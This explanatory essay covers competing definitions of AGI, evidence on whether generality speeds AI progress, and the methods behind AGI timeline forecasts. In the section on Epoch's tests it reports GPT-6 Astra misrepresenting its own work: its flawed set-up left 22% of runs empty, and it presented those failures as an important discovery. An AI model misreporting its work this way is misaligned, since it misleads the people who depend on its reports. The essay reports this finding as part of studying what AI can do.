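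*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Since occupations consist of tasks, the thresholds for automating all tasks and all occupations should be almost the same.

LEAP defines AGI as a system that beats 90th-percentile professionals on 90% of their tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with how professionals performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better by using AI. Strictly speaking, panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

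Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with five levels in *Levels of AGI* (2024):

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: at least at the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- Virtuoso: at least at the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

They rate narrow and general systems separately. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Genewein and colleagues, most of them also at Google DeepMind, use "AGI" for the Competent level, which they describe as median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Leaving out "skilled" makes the level much easier to reach, because the median adult can't program at all.

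*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, compares AI with a well-educated adult. It uses a theory of human intelligence from psychology to score ten abilities, such as mathematics, reading and writing, visual processing and speed. Each ability is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

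Averaging scores across abilities lets a system with no memory score 90% if it does well enough on everything else. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), Fares Fourati proposed a stricter score that penalises uneven abilities, which lowers GPT-5's result to about 24%.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses the thresholds it thinks matter most for what happens next. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly, when it would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than have a team of the world's best researchers without any AI. Their Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

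### One system and ten verdicts

A hypothetical system called Juno outperforms 95% of professionals on 92% of their tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The remaining 8% require judgment about what is worth doing, such as choosing a research problem. Juno costs three times as much as a person and can't control a robot. It forgets everything when a job ends, but it can leave notes for itself to reread.

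The table includes two more definitions. Under RAND's definition, from Sarma and colleagues, an AGI matches or beats people at most economically valuable work across many fields. The business professor Ethan Mollick defines it more loosely in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) as "an AI as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks on a computer.

| Threshold | Does Juno meet it? | What decides |
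|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | No | It can't do physical tasks, and it costs more than people |
| Full automation of labour | No | It can't replace plumbers |
| LEAP's AGI | Yes | It meets the requirements for performance, tasks and cost |
| DeepMind's levels | Expert, or not general | Whether rereading notes counts as learning a skill |
| AGI as Genewein and colleagues use it | Yes | It beats the median person on most cognitive tasks |
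| Hendrycks and co-authors | No, at most 90% | It stores no long-term memories |
| RAND's AGI | Unclear | Whether "most" work includes physical work |
| Mollick's AGI | Yes | It beats most experts at most computer tasks |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | No | A company would rather have people who can choose good problems |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | No | The top 5% of experts still do better |

Small changes to Juno would reverse some of these verdicts. A lasting memory could make it an AGI under Hendrycks and co-authors' definition without making it better at any job. Better judgment about research could make it a Superhuman AI Researcher, even though it still couldn't fix a tap.

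The cost limits matter less than they seem to. If the cost of a fixed capability keeps falling about 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye found on five benchmarks, Juno will be as cheap as a person in about five months. Even a system that barely meets LEAP's limit of five times the human cost would match that cost in less than eight months.

The choice between "every" and "most" matters much more. Suppose there are 300 non-physical occupations and a system has a 99% chance of being good enough at each, independently of the others. It will almost certainly be good enough at most of them, but the chance that it is good enough at all 300 is only about 5%. Real failures cluster, so the true chance would be higher, but failing at a single occupation would still rule out AGI under LEAP's definition.

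Agreeing on a definition of general intelligence would end only some of the disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the timing.

### Does generality cause progress?

Generality could simply be a result of spending more. Developers train models on text and tasks from every field because customers work in every field, so breadth would grow with budgets even if it did nothing to speed up progress. The argument that it is also a cause goes like this:

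1. Skills carry over from one domain to another.
2. One training effort therefore improves a model at many things, including some that nobody trained it for.
3. Research draws on many skills, so a general model can do more of it than a narrow one.
4. Greater generality therefore makes further progress faster and cheaper.

If skills carry over from one task to another, generality is a driver of progress. Without that transfer, developers would have had to pay for each ability separately and would have achieved less with the same money.

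The usual evidence for transfer is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Researchers summarise this with a common factor, as psychologists do for human intelligence:

score = λg + e

Here g is a model's general ability, λ is how strongly a particular benchmark depends on it, and e is everything specific to that model on that benchmark. If g explains most of the differences between models, a single number for each model captures most of the information in its benchmark scores.

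A single general factor explains most of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that one component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation among public models, and three components for about 97%. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a strong general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also assigns each model a single ability score, accounts for a similar share of the variation.

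But a common factor can appear without any transfer. Suppose that skill in mathematics depends only on mathematical training data and skill in law only on legal data. One company buys 1 unit of each, another buys 10 and a third buys 100. The third company's model will be best at both subjects and the first company's worst, so the scores will correlate perfectly, even though deleting the legal data would leave every mathematics score unchanged. In practice, large companies buy more of everything, so the common factor partly measures their budgets.

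A better test is to train a model on one subject and test it on others. Huan and colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They first evaluated more than 20 open-weight models that developers had tuned for reasoning, and most of those that had improved at mathematics gained little elsewhere. They then trained Qwen3-14B only on mathematics, using different methods. The gains carried over to other subjects when they used reinforcement learning, but the model often got worse at other things when they trained it to imitate worked solutions.

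So the premise about transfer is true for only some training methods. This fits o1's unexpected improvement in legal reasoning. It may also explain why progress sped up in 2024, when developers turned to reinforcement learning, since each training effort may have begun to improve a wider range of abilities. But if transfer were very strong, models would have fewer gaps in their abilities than they do.

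Some of the gaps in a model's abilities are small. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the Epoch Capabilities Index by subject. At its launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 led on software engineering with 167. Six points is about five months of progress at the recent pace.

Other gaps between skills are much larger. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites METR's finding that time horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for the main set of tasks. A model that could handle five hours of programming might then manage only three to eight minutes of clicking through websites. Both horizons were doubling about twice a year, which would put computer use roughly three years behind. The matching growth rates suggest a shared cause, which could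 be more computing power rather than general intelligence, or they could result from separate training in each skill.

### Can a general system do research?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) directly tested the premise about research, too. Agents had to find a new training technique that worked as well as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method human researchers had recently devised in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran on models that had never seen this method. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of its gain, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

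This is far worse than Anthropic's result, in which agents closed 97% of the gap between a weak supervisor and the best possible performance. The tests differ in many ways, so the results don't contradict each other. Owen and Bye also set a harsh standard by choosing an idea that had already worked. Most human researchers who set out to improve a training method don't match a successful paper either. A fairer comparison would give the same brief and budget to people who hadn't read the paper. A single innovation is also too small a sample to show how well AI does research in general.

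AI might also speed up research without becoming very general, as in the model by Cunningham and colleagues that separates narrow capabilities from broad ones. The AI Futures Project's thresholds also allow for this, since a company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher before it has an AI that beats top experts at everything else. A chatbot's knowledge of medieval history, for example, probably doesn't help to design its successor. Good judgment and the ability to learn unfamiliar things quickly are the parts of generality that matter most for the pace of progress.

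### ARC-AGI-3

Unfamiliar tasks are the best test of that ability. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation published in March 2026, is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore to work out each game's rules and goal. People could solve all the games, while frontier models scored under 1%.

Six months later, OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, but it scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, so which company appears to lead depends on the set-up used.

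MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building agents, explains that the adapter in the September test preserved the model's reasoning between steps. A person who forgot the reason for each move after making it would also struggle with an unfamiliar game. OpenAI's products normally keep this reasoning, so the adapted score is arguably more realistic. It is misleading only when compared with the scores of older models that ran without the adapter, as it was in OpenAI's launch chart.

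The newsletter Latent Space reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the September launch that AGI had arrived. According to MindStudio, ARC Prize was more cautious, calling the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but warning that a perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence. The definition from Hendrycks and co-authors supports this caution, because reasoning about new problems is only one of the ten abilities it includes and counts for only 10% of the total score.

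Developers may also have trained their models on similar games after March, which would make the improvement less general than it looks. But models improved quickly at Slay the Spire, a strategy game that nobody designed as a test of AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* of October 23 that the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty, also within six months. So the ARC-AGI-3 scores probably reflect a real gain in learning unfamiliar games, though it is unclear how far that gain extends to ordinary work.

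### Real work at Epoch

Epoch AI has tested this on its own staff's jobs. In the first attempt, in February 2026, researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks, and they failed all of them. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article with so many small errors that, even after giving it about forty comments, Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text of an article from one website to another and then made up the footnotes.

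*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a regular test of six models on 11 of Epoch's own tasks. For each task, a rubric lists what an employee's work would have to achieve, and only a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65%.

This doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since models may earn the easiest points first. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the failures as an important discovery about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a chart too cluttered to read.

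In the November round, no model met the employee standard on any task. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 did 17 points better. The two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a gap that large suggests that the common factor doesn't capture much of what matters at work. Models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and overlook the most important findings.

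The result "no model on any task" makes AI sound less useful than it is, partly because Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Two Claude models also matched an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. Work that fails the standard can still save time. For example, language models drafted most of RAND's review of AGI forecasts, while researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text.

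The Remote Labor Index, a larger test, has agents attempt real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and people compare the results with those of a paid professional. GPT-5, which Hendrycks and co-authors scored at 57%, produced acceptable work on only 1.7% of the projects, and the best agent at the time reached 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, nearly twice the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8. The newer models also had better scaffolds, so improved weights don't explain the whole gain.

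A model can lack several abilities and still get a good average score, but a freelance project often fails if one essential part is bad. Suppose a project needs ten different skills. A model with a 90% chance of getting each part right would complete only about 35% of such projects (0.9¹⁰), while a model with a 98% chance would complete about 82%. Small, broad improvements can therefore lead to a sudden jump in usefulness, which is one reason to expect that generality will matter more for the economy as models approach human level.

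After trying Fable 5.2, Mollick called it "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still does much worse than people at important parts of many tasks. The gaps no longer come from simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. Mollick's assessment matches Epoch's results better than Brockman's announcement does.

### From AGI to superintelligence

General intelligence might do more to drive progress once AI has reached it. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues examine how AI could go from the level of a typical person to artificial superintelligence (ASI). They start from a measure of intelligence that two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed in 2007:

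Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is how well the system π does at the task μ, and the sum runs over every task that a computer could simulate. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, so a 10-bit task counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, but it shows that intelligence can be a continuous scale, with AGI and ASI as two rough regions and no natural line at human level.

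They require an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and to do so at least ten times as fast. The experts are limited to 2010 technology, because otherwise they could build an ASI and ask it for the answer.

*From AGI to ASI* describes four pathways, which could run at the same time and speed each other up.

**Scaling.** More computing power allows more search, which helps if much of intelligence is a search for good answers. But blind search fails even in chess, and most breakthroughs have come from better guesses about where to look. A developer could instead run millions or billions of fast copies of a human-level system, which Genewein and colleagues think would be hard to distinguish from superintelligence. They doubt whether the supply of money, energy and chips can keep growing for long enough. Existing abilities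 would get cheaper even if spending stopped growing. If the computing cost of a given job falls fourfold a year, one that costs $1 billion today will cost about $244,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten.

**New paradigms.** Researchers could add abilities that today's models lack, such as the ability to keep learning, or replace the transformer with something quite different. Brain-like chips, for example, might use far less energy. This pathway is almost impossible to forecast because describing the next breakthrough in detail would require already having done most of the work behind it.

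**Self-improvement** is broader than the feedback in Cunningham and colleagues' growth equation, where AI improves the methods for building AI. AI can also produce proofs, software and training data that later systems reuse. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess by learning from its own games, without any change to its design. AI systems might also specialise, which would free resources for more systems. All of this requires reliable ways to judge work that is better than people's. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for any process in which they grade their own work.

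**Many cooperating agents.** A company of AI agents could be more capable than any of its members, as human companies are. Its chief executive could in a sense talk to every employee, so it would need fewer layers of management. But human organisations gain a lot from their members' different skills, and it is unclear whether copies of one model can gain in the same way. So far, teams of agents have mostly benefited from working in parallel. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams often did worse than a single agent, which suggests that agents won't automatically coordinate well.

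On all of these pathways, generality would be a cause of progress. A company could assign a million general AI workers to whatever was holding progress back, whether that was chip design, cleaning data or negotiating with a power company, while a million copies of a chess program could only play chess. Some obstacles would remain, because a new chip factory takes years to build and some experiments can't be sped up.

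The evidence for the four possible pathways is uneven. Only scaling has enough of a track record to base a forecast on. Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement could lead to anything from an explosion of capabilities to gains that soon end.

### The sceptics' argument

Many researchers doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

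The most persuasive version of this view concerns continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills from experience:

1. People get much better at a job during their first months, and they keep what they learn.
2. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so it starts each new job from the same point.
3. Notes are a poor substitute, because many skills are hard to put into words.
4. A larger model of the same design would have the same problem.

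The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel illustrated the point about notes in June 2025 with a saxophone lesson. A student plays once, makes mistakes and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play. No student will learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes are.

Later results have weakened the argument without refuting it. If GPT-6.2 Astra's extra 30 points on ARC-AGI-3 came from keeping its reasoning between steps, written memory can help a lot, at least over the length of a game. Agents also now finish some tasks that take a person a working week. But Fable 5.1's cluttered chart resembles the failure Patel described. A new designer would have learned Epoch's style from the same examples, or at least after a few corrections, and would still have known it the next month.

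The AAAI result is harder to judge because "current approaches" have changed a lot since. Training after pretraining, much of it with reinforcement learning, has begun to use as much computing power as pretraining or more. The progress since 2025 makes the doubts of the 76% look weaker only if this training counts as scaling rather than as a new approach. Even then, no model has met the strictest definitions of general intelligence yet.

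The majority view also has support from people who expect AI to advance much further. Genewein and colleagues see a fairly broad consensus that today's recipe of pretraining, tuning and longer thinking is not enough for AGI. They think some missing pieces, including continual learning, will probably come from extensions of current methods that large research teams are already working on. Someone can therefore agree with the 76% and still expect AGI soon, since the respondents rejected one route to AGI and their answer doesn't cover how long it will take to find another.

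Some sceptics make a deeper objection, which Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. Models learn mainly from human text, so they learn human concepts and may be unable to form new ones from raw experience, as scientists sometimes do. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof makes this harder to believe, even though mathematicians dispute who had the central idea. The evidence for the barrier seems stronger outside mathematics. Epoch's models recycled existing ideas on research tasks, and the agents that Owen and Bye tested fell far short of the human-devised training method. In mathematics, an agent can use a proof checker to confirm at once that a strange new idea works, but in most research it has to recognise a promising idea long before anyone can prove it right.

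## How dates for general intelligence are derived

People who agree on a definition of AGI can still disagree by decades about when it will arrive. Researchers call a forecast of that date a timeline, and it usually gives probabilities for different years. Most timelines rest on an argument with four premises:

1. Measure: some quantity, such as METR's time horizon, tracks how capable AI is.
2. Trend: the quantity will keep growing at its past rate, or at another rate that the forecaster can predict.
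3. Threshold: at some particular value, AI reaches a new level of ability.
4. Meaning: that level of ability is AGI, or will soon lead to it.

If the quantity keeps doubling, the date follows from a short formula:

time left = d × log₂(threshold / current value)

Here d is the doubling time. A quantity that doubles every six months and still has to grow 16-fold will reach its threshold in two years.

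### Changing one premise at a time

A small model from August 2026 shows how much each input affects the predicted date. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use it to predict when an AI company will have an Automated Coder, meaning that the company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They measure progress by coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1.

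Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, put the current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the threshold at 20x. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

| Change | Date of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest | November 2027 |
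| Doubling time of 8 months | June 2029 |
| Threshold of 32x, as in the group's full model | September 2028 |
| Current uplift of 4x, as Anthropic's staff reported | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2x, near the top of METR's second trial | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 1.04x, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | April 2030 |

Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x delays the date by less than four months, but plausible values for today's uplift give dates that span more than two and a half years. A lot of the uncertainty about the date therefore comes from uncertainty about how useful AI is now.

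Forecasters who share a model can also reach very different dates once they add their own judgment. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, with a 90% chance by April 2030. Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 90% chance by October 2070.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Survey respondents give dates or probabilities directly, without stating which measure or trend they had in mind. The threshold for general intelligence is the weakest premise, because small differences in its wording can make people imagine very different things.

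The AI Impacts surveys are the best-known example. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecasts in the 2023 round were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. A consistent forecaster should give almost the same date for both, because high-level machine intelligence covers every task and full automation covers every occupation, but the medians are 69 years apart.

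Psychologists call this a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by how a question is presented rather than what it asks. Respondents may have thought of short, separate pieces of work when they read "tasks" and of surgeons and judges when they read "occupations". Some may also have considered whether society would accept machines in those jobs, although the survey asked only about feasibility. We can't tell which date is closer to what researchers believe, so quoting 2047 without 2116 makes their opinion look much clearer than it is.

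Both medians moved earlier, from 2060 and 2164 a year before. This is decent evidence that researchers' expectations shifted, since a flaw in the wording should affect both rounds similarly.

Sarma and colleagues also describe an older criticism, that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The evidence for this is a small set of predictions. The AI Impacts medians don't fit the pattern well, because the predicted time until high-level machine intelligence fell from 38 years in the 2022 survey to 24 in the next one.

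Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect predictions from anyone and later score them. According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Platforms have to define AGI by events they can verify. These definitions usually set a lower bar than those in surveys, which leads to earlier dates.

Skill at forecasting ordinary questions may not carry over to forecasting AGI. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers don't yet know how this success declines on other kinds. The same doubt applies to human forecasters, because no one, human or AI, has a record of correctly predicting the arrival of general intelligence.

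### LEAP's dates

The LEAP panel gave its latest published AGI dates in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

People often repeat the year 2050 without the condition attached to it. To remove the condition, multiply the two probabilities:

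P(AGI by a given year) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(by that year, if before 2100)

| Year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057 if it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the products. Experts who are nearly certain of AGI probably also expect it sooner.

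LEAP's demanding definition of AGI pushes the dates later. On average, the same experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, compared with the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some of them apparently expect AI to transform society before it can outdo professionals in every non-physical occupation.

The question is also about when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, not when it will exist. They might agree years late if they wait for proof covering every occupation, or too early if they are swayed by excitement.

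### The dispute over LEAP's wording

LEAP's first report, in 2025, misdescribed the answers to a similar question. Panelists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid", over "moderate" and "slow", as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The report presented the average prediction, 23%, as the average expert's estimate of the chance of rapid progress.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal shows that the chance of rapid progress can differ from the chance that a panel will judge progress to be rapid. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects the panel to recognise it 90% of the time when it happens and to wrongly see it 20% of the time when it doesn't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

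Because the experts predict what share of the panel will call progress rapid, the same published number can reflect different beliefs about progress itself. An expert who is certain that progress will be slow, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway, should answer 23%. So should an expert who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress and trusts the panel to judge it unanimously and correctly.

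At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, since it was three and a half pages long. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* separately objected that respondents had only three scenarios to choose from. The slow scenario already included robots that make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes. Anyone who expected less could still choose it as the closest match, but the scenario may have made fast progress seem normal.

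The institute corrected its text, but its researchers defended the approach because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas the institute can count the panelists' votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings. That seems fair, because the dispute concerned one question out of 18. But titotal replied that this question was the closest the survey came to asking whether AI will soon transform the world, and suggested asking experts what they themselves believe as well as a question that the institute can score.

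The 2026 question about AGI is better in one respect, because respondents give the probability that a majority will agree rather than a share of the panel. Their answers still combine a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. A delay of a few years in recognising AGI would matter little for a forecast of around 2050 but a lot for one of 2028.

### Extrapolating trends

Trend extrapolation uses an explicit measure, and anyone can check the past data. But the result depends on which past period the forecaster chooses. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. The time horizon must double 5.6 times to grow from a working week of 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours. That would take 2.1 years at the fastest of these rates and 3.2 years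 at the slowest.

The weakest premise is again the threshold, since nobody knows how long a task an AI must complete to count as AGI, or even as an Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo had assumed an Automated Coder needed a horizon of three years at an 80% success rate, but lowered this to one year after Claude Opus 4.6 proved impressive. Dividing the threshold by three removes about 1.6 doublings, which moves the forecast about six months earlier if the horizon doubles every four months.

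Kokotajlo had also just shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. These changes and newer data moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland and colleagues doubted that any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, which is partly why they turned to coding uplift.

They also disagreed with other researchers about the shape of the trend. The 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours in April 2026. If it doubles every four months, it will reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, in October 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median at the time. To get there by mid-2028, the horizon would have to double faster and faster. That might happen if AI speeds up research, or if very long tasks require few skills that long tasks don't.

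### Compute-based models

Compute-based models predict when developers will have enough computing power for AGI. The most influential is Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* from 2020, which used the human brain as one of its reference points. Its argument runs roughly like this:

1. Estimate how much computing the brain does.
2. Estimate how much compute it would take to train a system of similar power.
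3. Project how cheaper chips, higher spending and better methods will bring this within reach.
4. Assume that a system trained with that much compute could be AGI.

Cotra's median estimate was around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that analyses with newer data on spending and methods put the date around 2030. They also stress that estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes in these estimates can shift the date by decades.

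How much this uncertainty matters depends on how fast compute grows. If the estimate of the compute needed is wrong by a factor of k, the date shifts by

ln(k) / ln(g) years

where g is the yearly growth factor of effective compute. With 15-fold growth, even a 10,000-fold error moves the date by only 3.4 years. If spending and methods stopped improving and only cheaper hardware remained, at about 1.5-fold a year, the same error would move it by 23 years. Rapid growth therefore makes the brain estimate less important, and a slowdown would make it important again.

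The weakest premise is that enough computing power produces general intelligence. A system can have as much computing power as a brain and still lack the right data or training method. Cotra's model makes its assumptions explicit, but it doesn't show that this premise is true.

In 2023, Tom Davidson extended this approach to include AI that helps with AI research. In his model, even partial automation speeds up the next steps, so the period between AI that helps researchers slightly and AI that replaces them may last only a few years. Sarma and colleagues point out that the result depends mostly on how quickly and how far AI can take over research tasks, both of which are very uncertain.

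### Scenarios

A scenario describes one possible future in detail. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI systems take over coding and then research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Because the scenario lays out specific events in order, readers can see how automated research is supposed to speed up AI progress and where that feedback might fail.

The weakest premise is that every step will happen on schedule. If a story needs five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening on time given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all five happen on time is only about 33%. Each added detail makes the story less probable, even if it also makes it more vivid.

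*Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year but had already moved to a median of 2028. Other team members had medians from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s, though many readers took the title as the date the team expected. The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, with about a one-in-five chance of faster progress.

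A scenario can still give a new date when one premise changes. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated when the scenario's final acceleration would happen if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario put it in 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or between late 2027 and mid-2029.

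### The AI Futures Project's update in November 2026

In August 2026, Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's most bullish forecaster, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. On November 10, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that one will probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, although the team is urging companies and governments to slow it.

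Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that Anthropic's capability index grew about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has grown 29 points a year since. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 14 points, it has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.75, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use.

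They then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Main input | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing research directions, extended in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported productivity gains, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
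| Uplift per ECI point | The growing gain in research output from each point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | A self-sustaining feedback loop in software alone | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures in which AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research-taste method gives two dates because one calculation includes uncertainty about the model's parameters and the other doesn't. The method based on uplift per ECI point gives December if staff reports of their own gains are accurate. It gives July if AI automated almost nothing a year ago and the whole speed-up has happened since, which implies steeper growth.

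The first three methods ignore any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. But the dates could also be too early if staff exaggerate how much AI helps them. The six methods in the table are less independent than they appear, because most rely on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own data. If Anthropic's data are misleading, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

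The filtered model is the least convincing of the six. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Filtering therefore discards more than 96% of its simulated futures and relies on the few that remain. When a model gives such a low probability to something that is then observed, the model may be wrong, in which case the remaining runs aren't a reliable guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but could not reach a strong conclusion.

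Adding one more fact also changes the filtered date. If AI was speeding up progress only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives later than February 2027, because the futures that also match this fact have slower growth than most of those that match only the November fact.

The argument depends most on METR's estimate. If the true speed-up is 1.1, the low end of METR's range, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has sped up progress by only 8%, and the case for moving the forecasts by that much mostly disappears. Most of the tests behind the estimate also have clear goals and checkable results, while a Superhuman AI Researcher needs good judgment about which problems are worth working on.

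### Company leaders and other forecasters

Leaders of AI companies have mostly given earlier dates than researchers have. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that the vast majority of its forecasts fall far short of these leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would match Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years.

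Company leaders can base their forecasts on unreleased models that outsiders can't see, but they also raise money by promising rapid progress. Heavy spending may show that a company believes its own forecasts, but Sarma and colleagues note that it may also reflect fear that a rival will reach general intelligence first.

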